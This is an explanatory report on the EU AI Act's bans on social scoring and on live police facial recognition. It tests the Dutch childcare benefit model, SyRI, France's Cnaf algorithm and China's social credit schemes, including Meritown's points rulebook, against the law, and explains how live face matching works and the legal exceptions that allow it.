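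On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court held in *ECLI:NL:RBDHA:2020:1878* that the legislation behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* reports that the court found the state's interest in fighting fraud too weak to justify the intrusion into privacy. One reason was that outsiders could not see or check how SyRI worked. *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, by the civil liberties group Liberties, adds that SyRI created a substantial risk of discrimination because the government used it in so-called problem neighbourhoods. The court ordered the government to stop using SyRI.

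The claimants only had to show that the legislation intruded too far into private life. Under the AI Act, they would also have had to show that SyRI was an AI system and that its scores led to bad treatment. But SyRI would fit one part of the ban better than the childcare model does, because it combined records that people had given to different agencies for different purposes.

### Testing the childcare model against the ban

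If the benefits office had still been running the model after February 2025, it would have been both provider and deployer, because it had built the model itself and was using it.

The model inferred from examples how many points a low income should add, and nobody at the benefits office wrote a rule for this. A government could therefore make only a weak argument that the model was ordinary statistics rather than an AI system on the grounds that staff chose the indicators and decided when to update it.

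The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model profiled applicants, because it estimated the risk of an error from their personal circumstances. A government could also argue that the model scored applications and not people, but nationality, income and family situation are personal characteristics.

The model less clearly meets the requirement that the evaluation cover "a certain period of time". It used debts and house moves, which accumulate over years, but it also used people's current nationality and household, and it calculated a new score every month. Under the European Commission's interpretation, the history of debts and moves would probably be enough to meet the requirement.

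The ban also requires that the score lead to unfavourable treatment. A high score led to a check and often a delayed payment, which would probably count, like the tax inspections in the Commission's example. A person made the final decision, but that doesn't help the government much because the model had selected whom to check. The link between the score and the reclaimed money is easier to contest, because caseworkers decided to reclaim it without seeing the score and applied the same rules to files selected in other ways.

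The main dispute would be about the two alternative grounds, unrelated context and unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The government has a good defence on the first. The amount of childcare benefit depends on income, so income is relevant data, and so are debts from earlier benefits. The relevance of house moves is more doubtful.

A claimant might instead point to how the scores were used later. Other teams used them to select addresses for joint inspections and to decide whether to investigate the benefits of people named in terrorist-financing cases, contrary to what the government had first told parliament. But according to Dienst Toeslagen, the accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that sharing scores with these partnerships had not directly led to cuts in benefits. The claimant would then have to identify some other bad treatment, such as the inspection.

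The second ground is stronger because the data protection authority found no objective justification for the nationality indicator. The Ministry of Finance replied that nationality alone could never lead to a check, and that most people selected would probably have been selected even if one of their characteristics had been different. That may be true of most of them, but caseworkers checked only the highest scores, so an indicator that raised scores must have put some people in that group.

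Reclaiming a whole year's benefit over a missing signature is also disproportionate by almost any standard, but that matters under the social-scoring ban only if the score led to the repayment demand. If officials would have demanded the same from anyone whose file they opened, a court might attribute the demand to the benefits law instead.

The model would therefore probably have breached the ban until October 2018, mainly because it used nationality as an indicator. A version without nationality or the age of the citizen number would have been much easier to defend, even if caseworkers had treated the people it selected just as harshly. Article 5(1)(c) can stop an agency from scoring people unfairly, but it would leave in place a harsh benefits law that officials apply by hand. Enforcement also depends on someone discovering the score, which Dutch parents had no way to do for years.

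### The French case and the effect of the ban

France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, still uses an algorithm to decide whom to check. In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged it before the Conseil d'État, the country's highest administrative court. Ten more had joined by January 2026, according to Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026). They want the court to ban the algorithm because of the extent of its surveillance and because they consider it discriminatory.

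Cnaf replaced its 2018 model with a new one in January 2026, while the case was under way, according to a court filing by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026). Cnaf published the new model's source code that month, having previously refused to disclose the code it was using. Five days later, it was still defending the secrecy of its current code in court, according to La Quadrature du Net.

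The claimants' best evidence may be an internal 2025 Cnaf study of both models. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the study recognised discriminatory effects.

Cnaf points to a new ethics committee and a charter on algorithms. It also reports detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover 29.2 million checks of all kinds, so they do not show how much the algorithm contributed.

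There is little sign that the AI Act's ban caused these changes. The lawsuit began almost four months before the ban applied. Notes from a November 2025 meeting of Cnaf's ethics group mention a high risk of litigation over such models across Europe, and the Council of Europe's advice since 2017 to abandon them. The group expected Cnaf to find it hard to avoid a debate about checking people at random instead. Two months later, almost a year after the ban took effect, Cnaf introduced another model that targets checks. Cnaf could defend this model by arguing that a check is a mild consequence and that the data are relevant to benefits. The Dutch government could defend a version of its own model that did not use nationality in much the same way.

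The ban could still gain influence if the Conseil d'État refers the case to the EU's Court of Justice, as the claimants want, because that court's interpretation would apply in every member state. In January 2026 the claimants expected a public hearing that spring, according to ENAR, an anti-racism network that publicised the case.

Dutch regulators have also continued to rely on older law. Six months after the ban took effect, the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, sent the tax authority its *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), urging it to test its automated selection tools against rules that include Article 22 of the GDPR, on automated decisions. The tax authority submitted a plan by the December deadline, and the regulator assessed it in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026).

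Denmark's welfare agencies use fraud-detection algorithms too. Amnesty International warned in November 2024 that these could lead to excessive monitoring and discrimination (Fortune, *Denmark's renowned safety net turns into a political battleground*, 2024). The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems may matter more to such agencies, once they apply, than the ban on social scoring.

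## China's social credit system and one city's points scheme

China's social credit system is a loose collection of blacklists, financial records, company ratings and city programmes, which different bodies run under different rules. It does not give citizens a national score. Most of the system concerns debts, taxes and business regulation. Some cities also score residents' everyday behaviour, and these points schemes are the part of the system closest to what the EU has banned.

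China's social credit system grew out of credit reporting. According to *China’s Social Credit System in 2021*, an overview by the German research institute MERICS, officials in the early 1990s wanted to make lending easier in rural areas, where people and small firms often had no documented financial history. Brussee, in *China’s social credit score*, adds that the system's designers drew on foreign credit scores, including those of SCHUFA, the German company in the Court of Justice's case on automated scoring. From about 2011 the government also wanted to address a general lack of trust in Chinese society. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, quote the phrase "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step" from the State Council's 2014 outline.

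The financial part still exists. China's central bank, the People's Bank of China, keeps records of loans and repayments, which lenders consult much as European lenders consult a credit agency. Companies have also built commercial scores, such as Alibaba's Sesame Credit. Brussee considers Sesame Credit only indirectly related to the state's system, and the central bank eventually denied the company a credit licence.

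Researchers' counts of the cities that score their residents differ. *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, counts 19 out of about 330 cities, while Chen and Grossklags found 56 local schemes in early 2024. The higher figure includes small county-level cities, a province-wide scheme in Hainan and some schemes without a clear scoring method. It also includes many schemes that mainly reward people, whereas SCCEI describes schemes that combine rewards with punishments.

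### How a court blacklist works

Chinese agencies keep blacklists of people and companies that have seriously broken the rules each agency enforces. They share these lists, so being blacklisted in one field can have consequences in another. For example, Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale, writes in an essay published by the European University Institute that a company blacklisted by the food regulator for selling tainted food may have difficulty when it applies to run a securities business.

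The courts keep the best-known blacklist, which names "judgment defaulters", people and companies that can comply with a court judgment but refuse to. Suppose a court orders a man to repay a loan of 200,000 yuan and he ignores the order. The lender asks the court to enforce the judgment, and the court tells him to pay and to declare his assets. The court can add him to the list if he has the money but still refuses to pay, or if he hides it, but not for being too poor to pay.

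The court then publishes his name and bars him from "high consumption", meaning spending he does not need for basic living or his business. For example, he cannot buy plane or high-speed train tickets, or send his children to expensive private schools. Other agencies and banks can see the entry and may refuse him contracts or loans. A court can also impose the spending limits alone, so a debtor who isn't on the blacklist may still be unable to fly.

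The court must remove a debtor from the list once he pays. Under the Supreme People's Court's rules, entries for evasion, such as hiding assets, last two years, and courts can add one to three years for violence or repeated breaches. A debtor who corrects the breach can leave the list early.

Courts made about 2.46 million new entries in 2024, according to the Supreme People's Court's report to the legislature in March 2025. The number fell 23.4% from 2023, the first fall in ten years. About 2.82 million entries ended that year through "credit repair", the official term for clearing one's record. Both figures count entries, so a person may appear more than once.

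Supporters of the list see it as a way to enforce court judgments. *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse*, a 2020 article in the newsletter Pekingnology by a writer who then worked for the state news agency Xinhua, explains that the losing party in a civil case often did not pay. They argue that a debtor who can afford flights should pay the creditor first.

Critics object to how far the restrictions reach. Daum notes that bans on plane tickets and other expensive purchases are essentially unique to the courts' list, and that Chinese lawyers still argue about their legality, scope and duration. In *Disregarding Blameworthiness, Prioritizing Deterrence* (2024), the legal scholar Yongxi Chen argues that punishments under the social credit system put deterrence ahead of how much blame a person deserves, which erodes individual autonomy. This criticism is less convincing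 when a court lists a debtor who hides money than when an agency passes on a record of a minor breach, because the courts' list at least depends on a finding that the debtor could have complied.

### How governments rate companies

Chinese officials rate companies more systematically than they rate people. National ministries grade firms in fields such as tax, food and environmental protection, and many local governments combine these grades with other records into a single public score. Brussee reports that the national market regulator also planned to grade companies nationwide from A to D.

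Zhejiang, a wealthy coastal province, was the first to publish such scores at the provincial level, in 2019. A firm there can earn up to 1,000 points and needs 850 for an "Excellent" rating. Legal compliance has the largest weight in every local system that Chen and Grossklags compared, at more than 40% of the total. "Social responsibility", which in Zhejiang mainly means charity and official honours, is worth up to 185 points there and up to 120 in Changde, a city in Hunan province.

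The consequence is mostly inspection. Zhejiang's regulators used a separate risk model to classify 186,000 enterprises as high-risk, 238,000 as medium-risk and 2.23 million as low-risk, and to help them carry out 220,787 inspections. Changde goes further by giving A-rated firms priority for public funding when other conditions are equal and barring E-rated firms from applying for government-funded projects.

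These scores probably do not measure compliance well. Milhaupt (2025) analysed the scores of firms in Zhejiang and found that politically connected firms scored higher. The difference came from the social responsibility category, which gives points for government awards. Brussee notes that Alibaba had the highest possible rating in Zhejiang even though regulators were investigating its monopolistic behaviour. A company may therefore gain as much from good relations with officials as from obeying the law.

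### How Meritown scores its residents

*Trusting by Numbers* (2024), by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, is the most detailed account of a points scheme, and SCCEI's brief summarises it. The paper covers the scheme in "Meritown", a pseudonym for a county-level city of one million people in northeast China. Officials present the scheme as a national model, and it tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in the country.

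Liu and Rona-Tas mainly analysed the city's 2019 rulebook. They sorted its rules by the behaviour and the people they covered, and searched two databases of Chinese law to see which offences the law already punished. They also read 45 other city documents and did fieldwork from 2019 to 2022, including observation in three communities and more than 100 interviews with residents and officials. This method shows in detail what officials could reward or punish, but gives less evidence of how often they did so.

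The rulebook contains 389 rules, of which 124 reward behaviour and 265 punish it. Every adult has a score linked to their national identity number and starts with 1,000 points, or grade A on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. Banks and agencies such as the traffic police supply some of the data, while staff of village and neighbourhood committees report everyday matters such as how people dispose of rubbish. Residents can appeal online against changes to their score.

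The table shows how several of these rules would apply to an imaginary public school teacher, with the point values that SCCEI gives. The rules on masks and disease control date from the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Event | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 1,000 |
| Works as a private tutor on the side | –20 | 980 |
| Does not wear a mask | –10 | 970 |
| Takes part in disease control | +100 | 1,070 |
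| Volunteers for 300 hours | +50 | 1,120 |
| Abuses a family member | –50 | 1,070 |

The teacher ends with more points than at the start, despite the abuse. Meritown's officials add up the points without considering the intent and circumstances of each act, as a court would, so 300 hours of volunteering cancel out an act of domestic abuse.

The rulebook lists 71 "severe" offences that immediately lower a person's grade, regardless of their points. A drunk-driving conviction, for example, takes someone from AAA to B. The teacher would face a similar drop if convicted, even with 1,070 points.

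A quarter of the 71 severe offences are political, the largest share of any category. Economic offences make up 20% and defying authority 15%. Two thirds of all political offences involve petitioning, which means taking a complaint to government offices. Chinese law allows this, but local officials often discourage it. If the two-thirds share holds among the severe offences, about a dozen of them concern petitions. A resident can therefore get a lower grade for using a legal procedure to complain about the local government.

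Residents with an AAA grade get perks such as discounts on heating bills, while police monitor those with a D. Much of the rulebook adds to existing penalties. Established laws or regulations cover 83% of the severe offences and 66% of the offences that cost points. The city can punish the rest even though no established law or regulation covers them. Officials can also change the rules quickly, as they did when they added penalties and rewards during the pandemic.

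The city gives public employees more ways to earn points than other residents have, but also penalises them for playing cards at work or showing a bad attitude towards clients. They must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only points from volunteering have counted. Other residents mostly depend on small rewards, such as two points for ten hours of volunteering, so they need 50 hours to make up for the ten points they lose for going without a mask once.

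Rural residents do worse than urban ones. According to SCCEI, they face 28% of penalties, compared with 12% for urban residents, and have 6% of reward opportunities, compared with 48%. These percentages presumably refer only to rules for particular groups, since 81% of the reward rules and 67% of the penalty rules apply to everyone. If so, the gap in rewards comes from only about a dozen rules. That gap could still matter a great deal, because a resident needs large rewards to reach AAA and a few rules may provide most of them.

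### Limits from Beijing

Points schemes were controversial in China too. Brussee writes that Suining reportedly deducted points for petitions and online comments, and that Suzhou planned penalties for people who cheated in online games. State media criticised many of the pilots, mostly because they restricted legal rights without authority or tracked behaviour unrelated to credit. The second complaint resembles the EU's condition about unrelated contexts.

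By 2019, the central authorities had said that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Wenzhou introduced a rewards-only scheme that year. Rongcheng had deducted points for littering and jaywalking, but in 2021 it made its scheme voluntary and dropped the penalties.

The State Council then set limits for the whole social credit system at a meeting on 26 November 2020. Officials may record conduct as credit information only if laws or regulations provide for this, and may declare a breach only on the basis of a legally binding document. Punishments must be proportionate, officials may not force banks or news media to join in, and people who correct a breach can apply to have their record cleared. Guiding Opinions of 18 December 2020 turned these decisions into formal policy. According to a summary by the legal writer Yanru Chen, *State Council Moves to Strengthen Social Credit System*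 (2021), officials should also take account of international practice and proceed cautiously where the public is concerned or divided.

Pekingnology explains that in Chinese legal usage, "laws or regulations" covers statutes, the State Council's own regulations, and regulations passed by the legislatures of provinces and of cities large enough to have districts. The phrase probably excludes rules made by ministries and city governments. Meritown, a county-level city, cannot pass such regulations. On this reading, its rulebook alone could not justify recording an offence, and the city would have to drop about a third of its penalties unless a higher body authorised them.

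Further restrictions in December 2021 narrowed the kinds of behaviour that credit records could include. The central government also has some leverage over cities through the National Center for Public Credit Information, which ranks them each month on a 100-point scale. Chen and Grossklags found that a city loses many points if it misuses social credit or extends it too widely. The ranking does not specifically reward cities for scoring their residents, but it gives up to 28 points for collecting credit data securely and accurately, so cities still have a reason to gather more of it.

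In March 2025, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued Opinions with 23 measures to improve the social credit system. The Opinions do not create a score for citizens, although *China's new social credit rules just dropped*, an International Intrigue newsletter article, called the system a "national scoring system" that China had just expanded. They do extend the system and make it more uniform, by calling for common rules that cover government bodies, companies, social organisations and individuals. They also repeat that penalties need a legal basis.

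The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates the social credit system, issued new rules on credit repair that took effect in April 2026. The rules divide breaches by severity. Agencies generally do not publish minor breaches. Ordinary breaches stay public for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. Someone who has corrected an ordinary breach can apply to have it removed after three months.

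China has no national statute on social credit. The planning agency published a draft law for comment in November 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's bill-tracking page, *Social Credit System Development Law*, listed it as not yet enacted. The main limits on local schemes are therefore in policy documents. Central officials can order a city to comply with these, but a resident who loses points would struggle to rely on the 2020 Guiding Opinions in court.

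### Chinese scoring and the wording of the EU ban

The table gives the main reason each part of the Chinese system might fall outside the ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) if a European authority ran it.

| Part | Main consequence | Main obstacle to applying the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Financial credit records | Easier or harder access to loans | The data relate to lending |
| Court blacklist | Spending limits and publicity | Courts decide case by case, without an AI score |
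| Company ratings | More or fewer inspections | The ban protects natural persons |
| Meritown's 2019 rules | Discounts, lower grades, police monitoring | Fixed point values are probably not AI |
| Hangzhou's personal score | Discounts and conveniences | Few or no penalties |

The court blacklist would not be social scoring even if a court used AI to find hidden assets, because debtors are listed for refusing to obey a judgment, not on the basis of a general evaluation. If an AI score decided who went on the list, a government could argue that spending limits are related to an unpaid debt. The limit on private schooling would be harder to defend as proportionate, because it also affects debtors' children, who did not incur the debt.

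Other agencies' blacklists raise more doubts about whether the contexts are related. Selling tainted food is weak evidence of whether someone understands securities, although a regulator could argue that both businesses require honesty. Here too, the ban would apply only if an AI system produced the evaluation.

Company ratings are the clearest example of scoring that the ban does not cover, even if they are political or inaccurate. Zhejiang's risk model may well be an AI system, and its scores have consequences, but most of the enterprises it rates are legal entities. The ban probably does protect sole traders.

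Meritown meets the conditions about treatment more clearly than any European example except the Commission's imaginary municipality, which also counts insufficient volunteering. Police monitoring is bad treatment on any definition. A low grade can reflect conduct at work, at home, in traffic and in dealings with the government, so most of the data come from contexts unrelated to the reason for monitoring someone. Lowering a person's grade for a legal petition has no legitimate aim. A public employee who loses the chance of promotion for not volunteering also has a strong complaint, because volunteering is normally unrelated to job performance.

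Some of the rewards are less of a problem. When AAA residents get a discount on heating, everyone else still pays the normal price. This is similar to an online shop offering some customers faster refunds, which the Commission accepts. But promotions are scarce, so rewarding one employee with a promotion comes at another's expense.

Meritown's scheme probably does not meet the condition that an AI system do the scoring. People wrote its 389 rules and set the value of each, and committee staff report much of the conduct. Software that only adds up these points does not make the inferences that define AI under the Act. Chen and Grossklags found similar fixed point tables in Changde, where a charitable donation earns 20 points and smoking in a prohibited place costs 30, and in Yiwu, where a donation of more than 10,000 yuan earns three points.

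Hangzhou's Qianjiang Score has more than five million registered users, and the city runs a big data laboratory to test and refine the model. Chen and Grossklags presume that the score uses a more complex algorithm, which the city keeps secret, so it could be an AI system. It offers rewards such as library loans without a deposit and seems to have no penalties. Among the schemes with published details, the one with severe penalties seems not to use AI.

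The ban would therefore apply more readily to the Dutch childcare benefit model, which learned its weights from past cases, than to Meritown. This is odd for a provision that many people associate with China, but the AI Act regulates AI. A European town that adopted Meritown's rulebook would still have to comply with older law, such as the human rights law that ended SyRI.

Meritown's scheme would probably meet every condition of the ban if the city started using software that learned from past records to predict which residents were untrustworthy, and based their grades on its predictions. Brussee points out that China has joined a United Nations pledge against using AI for social scoring. The pledge is consistent with a system that has so far depended mostly on lists and paperwork, though it surprised people who believed a national score existed.

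### Exaggerated myth or real social control

Brussee calls the national score "more bogeyman than reality" and describes a fragmented system that uses little digital technology and deals mainly with businesses. A paper by the research firm Gavekal, carried by the Dutch investment site Fondsnieuws, also rejects popular claims that the system uses AI, online shopping records or social media posts, and that it rates people by what their friends do. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* adds that vague goals, a lack of money and disputes between institutions threatened even this more limited system.

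Reporting from Rongcheng supports this view. *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, a South China Morning Post article from before the city dropped its penalties, describes public notice boards that show villagers' points as little red stars, with six stars making a flag. In the city centre, few people had heard of the scheme after seven years of official promotion. Chen and Grossklags found that personal scoring schemes elsewhere mostly offer rewards and that city governments often mention no penalty for a low score. Brussee says few people use the remaining schemes and compares them to airline loyalty programmes.

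The system can be seen as a form of social control even without a national score. In *From datafication to data state*, Cheung and Chen warn that China could become a "data state", in which the state shapes a person's image in official data and that image comes to dominate the person. One of their worries is that officials evaluate people out of context. In Meritown, for example, a petition to the government can affect a grade that also determines someone's heating bill.

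Meritown's scheme also suggests that some cities were slow to obey Beijing. Brussee writes that pilot cities "quickly followed suit" after the central authorities ruled out penalties by 2019. Yet Meritown, a model city, adopted a rulebook with 265 penalties that year and added more during the pandemic. It may have withdrawn them since Liu and Rona-Tas finished their fieldwork in 2022, as Rongcheng did with its own.

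Liu's dissertation on the same city, *Governing Everything*, gives reasons to doubt both accounts. Liu found that officials collected data only on certain groups and for certain purposes, often to prove to their superiors that they governed well. Residents also kept questioning what the scores meant. Liu compares the resulting data to a zoo, a controlled environment that does not show life in the wild. Knight's dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), similarly describes a Communist Party vision of governing through technology that often clashed with how officials carried it out.

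There is strong evidence that China has no national score and that most city schemes now have little effect on daily life. The system can still do harm. The court blacklist imposes real restrictions in millions of cases, although it works more like strict debt enforcement than like a rating of character. Gaps in the data also protect some people less than others. Officials may know little about how most residents of Meritown behave, but they know who has petitioned them, because petitioners come to their offices. The rulebook allowed officials to lower petitioners' grades, but it does not show how often they did.

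## The EU ban on live facial recognition by police

Article 5(1)(h) of the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition, or similar technology, to identify people in public places. It restricts the surveillance itself, whereas the ban on social scoring depends on how someone treats people after scoring them. National laws can make exceptions only for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing serious threats, and finding suspects of serious crimes. The ban does not cover border checks, searches of recorded video or shops that scan customers for their own purposes.

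### How live face matching works

Live face matching takes a few seconds. A camera films people as they pass, and software finds each face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers describing features such as the distance between the eyes. The software compares the template with those in a watchlist of people the police are looking for and gives each comparison a similarity score. If a score is above a set threshold, the system alerts an officer, who decides whether to stop the person.

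A lower threshold catches more wanted people but produces more false alerts about people who look like them. A longer watchlist also tends to produce more false alerts, because the software compares each passer-by with more faces.

London's Metropolitan Police, which EU law does not bind, scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and reported that 0.0003% of them led to a false alert, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force recorded ten false alerts, or about three per million faces. If a city's cameras scanned ten million faces a day with the same false alert rate, they would produce about 30 false alerts a day, or almost 11,000 a year.

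Even with a low error rate per face, most alerts can be false if few wanted people walk past. South West Londoner, a local news site, reports that only 0.56% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. But the British Transport Police got one false alert and no correct ones after scanning over 330,000 faces at London railway stations, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the British privacy group Big Brother Watch. This system found nobody on the watchlist, but it may have been just as accurate, since the Metropolitan Police's error rate per face would also produce about one false alert in 330,000 faces.

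Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved black people. The force says the sample is very small and the imbalance is not statistically significant. Whether it is significant depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If the share was 40%, an imbalance this large would occur by chance only about once in 80 times. The force also says that no false alert led to an arrest. However, South West Londoner describes a mistaken stop in which officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents.

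### Why lawmakers restricted it

Lawmakers gave their reasons for the ban in Recital 32 of the Act. Live identification can affect the private life of a large part of the population, create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from demonstrating. Errors can lead to discrimination by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability. Police also act on an alert immediately, which leaves little opportunity to check or correct it.

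The argument about errors has weakened as the technology has improved. The argument about surveillance doesn't depend on errors, since a system that never made mistakes would make it even harder to attend a protest anonymously. But this argument applies almost equally to recorded video, because a protester may not care much whether the police identify them on the spot or the next day. Only the argument about immediacy explains why the Act bans live identification but regulates retrospective identification.

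### From a full ban to a ban with exceptions

The Commission's 2021 draft already allowed exceptions, such as finding missing children and preventing imminent terrorist attacks, as Biometric Update's *Public surveillance biometrics in Europe could be crushed* noted. In June 2023 the European Parliament supported a full ban on live biometric surveillance, but national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, wanted police to keep powers to use it.

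Police officers lobbied for these powers. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes how the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions in a May 2022 statement, while an informal group of police officers called the European Clearing Board worked less visibly to weaken the Act's safeguards. A document that Statewatch obtained credits the Board with "important changes" to the Council's position, including on remote biometrics. Lobbyists have reason to overstate their influence, though, and some governments needed little persuading. Statewatch says the French authorities played a key role in weakening the safeguards.

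By November 2023, Parliament was considering accepting limited live use in exchange for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *UN rights chief remote biometric surveillance of protests brings unacceptable risks*. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned in a letter at the time that scanning crowds or protests was indiscriminate. Negotiators reached a deal in December after three days of talks. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* describes it as a departure from Parliament's position. Parliament lost its full ban, and the final text was much closer to what governments wanted.

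### Five conditions

The ban applies only to the use of remote biometric identification systems in real time, in publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement. If a use does not meet all of these conditions, the system is usually classified as high-risk instead.

**Remote biometric identification** means establishing who people are, without their active involvement and typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a database. The data can come from people's faces, their voices, or how they walk or type. A passport gate only verifies that a traveller matches the picture in their own passport, so it falls outside the ban. Passengers are actively involved when they step up to a scanner to enter a metro station, but not when a ceiling camera films them, even if a sign announces the camera.

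The European Commission also applies the definition to police body cameras that film a demonstration indiscriminately and match faces. It says the definition can cover systems for following a suspect through the streets. These fit less well, because software can follow someone from camera to camera without identifying them or consulting a database.

Use of live facial recognition begins when the police switch on the matching function and make the first comparison. They can install cameras capable of live matching without breaching Article 5.

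**Real time** means without significant delay. The Act does not define this in minutes, but the Commission considers a delay significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Scanning visitors' faces as they enter a concert is therefore real-time identification. If the police film the visitors and search the recording after the concert to find out who started a fight, the identification is retrospective. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately checks the photo against a database may also fall under the ban.

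**Publicly accessible spaces** include any physical place open to an undetermined number of people, even if they need a ticket. Shops, stadiums, trains and doctors' offices all count, regardless of who owns them. Websites, prisons, offices with badge entry and border checkpoints do not, so an airport's passport control area is excluded even though its main hall is covered.

**Law enforcement** covers preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out criminal penalties and protecting public security. A company can also do this on behalf of the police, but only if the police instruct it on all major aspects and supervise it. The ban doesn't cover a bank that looks for fraudsters on its own account. In some countries, it also doesn't cover searches for vulnerable missing people, because the authorities there treat such searches as an administrative matter. The GDPR applies to these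 searches instead.

### The three exceptions

Under the first exception, police may use live facial recognition to search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for missing people. If a kidnapper is moving a child by car, for example, police may use it to look for the child within a defined area and period. Adults have a right to disappear, so the European Commission expects some cause for concern, such as a suicide note, before police search for a missing adult this way.

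The second exception covers a "specific, substantial and imminent" threat to people's lives or physical safety, such as a tip that a former student is about to attack his university with particular weapons. A threat to a power plant or water supply can also count if it would endanger lives. The standard for terrorist attacks is lower, because the threat need only be genuine and foreseeable. The Commission relies here on earlier rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, which require "sufficiently concrete circumstances". A high national alert level alone would probably not be enough, since the threat must be of an attack and not of terrorism in general.

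The third exception allows the police to locate or identify people suspected or convicted of the offences listed in Annex II of the Act. The table groups the annex's 16 entries, following the text published by Osborne Clarke.

| Group | Offences |
|---|---|
| Violence and exploitation | Murder and grievous bodily injury; rape; kidnapping, illegal restraint and hostage-taking; human trafficking; sexual exploitation of children and child pornography; trade in human organs or tissue |
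| Terrorism and attacks | Terrorism; sabotage; seizure of aircraft or ships; crimes within the jurisdiction of the International Criminal Court |
| Illegal trafficking | Drugs; weapons, munitions and explosives; nuclear or radioactive materials |
| Other | Organised or armed robbery; environmental crime; participation in a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences |

The offence must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, whatever sentence a particular suspect is likely to get. Recital 33 presents the threshold as a way to ensure the offence is serious enough. But national criminal law defines the offences and sets the sentences, so police might be allowed to search for a suspected polluter in one country and not in its neighbour. The Future of Privacy Forum expects practice to differ between countries for this reason.

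The list includes environmental crime but leaves out sexual assault of adults that falls short of rape, so the crimes were not chosen by harm alone. The list's origin may explain the choice. According to the European Commission, the first five entries match crimes on which the EU treaties already allow common rules, and the others are priorities for police cooperation.

Under all three exceptions, Article 5(2) lets the police use live matching only to "confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual". In the Commission's reading, police who have information that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place may load the faces of all its known members, even if they do not know which of them will carry it out. The requirement restricts only whom the police may look for, so the cameras still scan everyone who walks past.

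### What the police must do

Police may use the exceptions only if a national law specifies which ones are available, for which offences, and who authorises each search. The government must send this law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it. National laws may be stricter than the Act but not looser. Hungary's use of facial recognition against people at banned Pride marches tests this limit.

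Suppose a country has such a law and its police want to find a kidnapped child. They would go through these steps:

1. Before first using the system, the police assess its effects on fundamental rights, including those of passers-by, and whether a less intrusive method would work.
2. They register the system in a section of an EU database that is closed to the public.
3. They ask a court or an independent authority to authorise this particular search. It must be necessary and proportionate, with strict limits on the time, the area and the people sought.
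4. In an emergency, they may start before registering the system or getting authorisation, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the request fails, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, along with any watchlist they built for the search.
5. If the system finds a match, at least two trained people check it separately before anyone acts on it.
6. The police notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority, which report to the Commission every year.

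The third step, authorisation, is probably the most important. The Commission infers from a Court of Justice ruling on phone data that a prosecutor who took part in the investigation is not independent enough to approve the search. Every use needs its own authorisation, so permission to install the cameras is not enough.

The emergency rule is reasonable for a kidnapping but risky for a short event such as a demonstration, which may be over before a judge sees the request. Deleting the data afterwards does not help someone the police have already stopped.

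The Act's requirement that two people check an identification will apply from 2 December 2027, along with its other rules for high-risk biometric identification systems. National law can waive the requirement where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Until the requirement applies, police must follow a weaker rule in Article 5(3), which forbids any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone if it is based solely on the system's output. A check by one officer might satisfy that rule.

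Article 5 already requires the rights assessment, but the article that specifies its contents is part of the postponed chapter. The Commission has told police to follow that article anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in a 2026 analysis that the Commission had still not published the template for these assessments.

The Commission must publish annual reports on live identification, but these will contain aggregated data and leave out sensitive operational details. People may therefore learn how often police in the EU used the technology, but not whether they themselves were scanned.

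### The Commission's examples

The table shows how the European Commission applies the ban to several cases in its Guidelines.

| Situation | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police scan fans outside a stadium for anyone on a broad watchlist | Prohibited | The list has no link to the match |
| Police scan festival visitors for anyone wanted for drug trafficking or sexual offences | Prohibited | The search is untargeted |
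| Police look for one wanted drug trafficker whom they expect at the festival | May be allowed | Listed offence and a specific suspect |
| Police look for a shoplifter | Prohibited | Shoplifting is not a listed offence |
| A shopping centre looks for shoplifters at the request of the police | Prohibited | It acts for the police |
| A supermarket looks for known shoplifters for itself | Not covered | This is not law enforcement |

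The stadium watchlist would fail because it includes people suspected of fraud and burglary, people of interest to intelligence services and vulnerable people with mental health problems. Some of those listed could be lawful targets, but the police have no information that any particular person will attend.

The Commission considers the festival search unlawful even though drug trafficking is on the list of offences, the people sought have outstanding arrest warrants, and the police scan only at the entrances. Its reason is that the police are hoping to come across wanted criminals and have no reason to expect any of them. On this reading, European police may not use live facial recognition in a busy street just to see who turns up, even if everyone on the watchlist is a suspected murderer.

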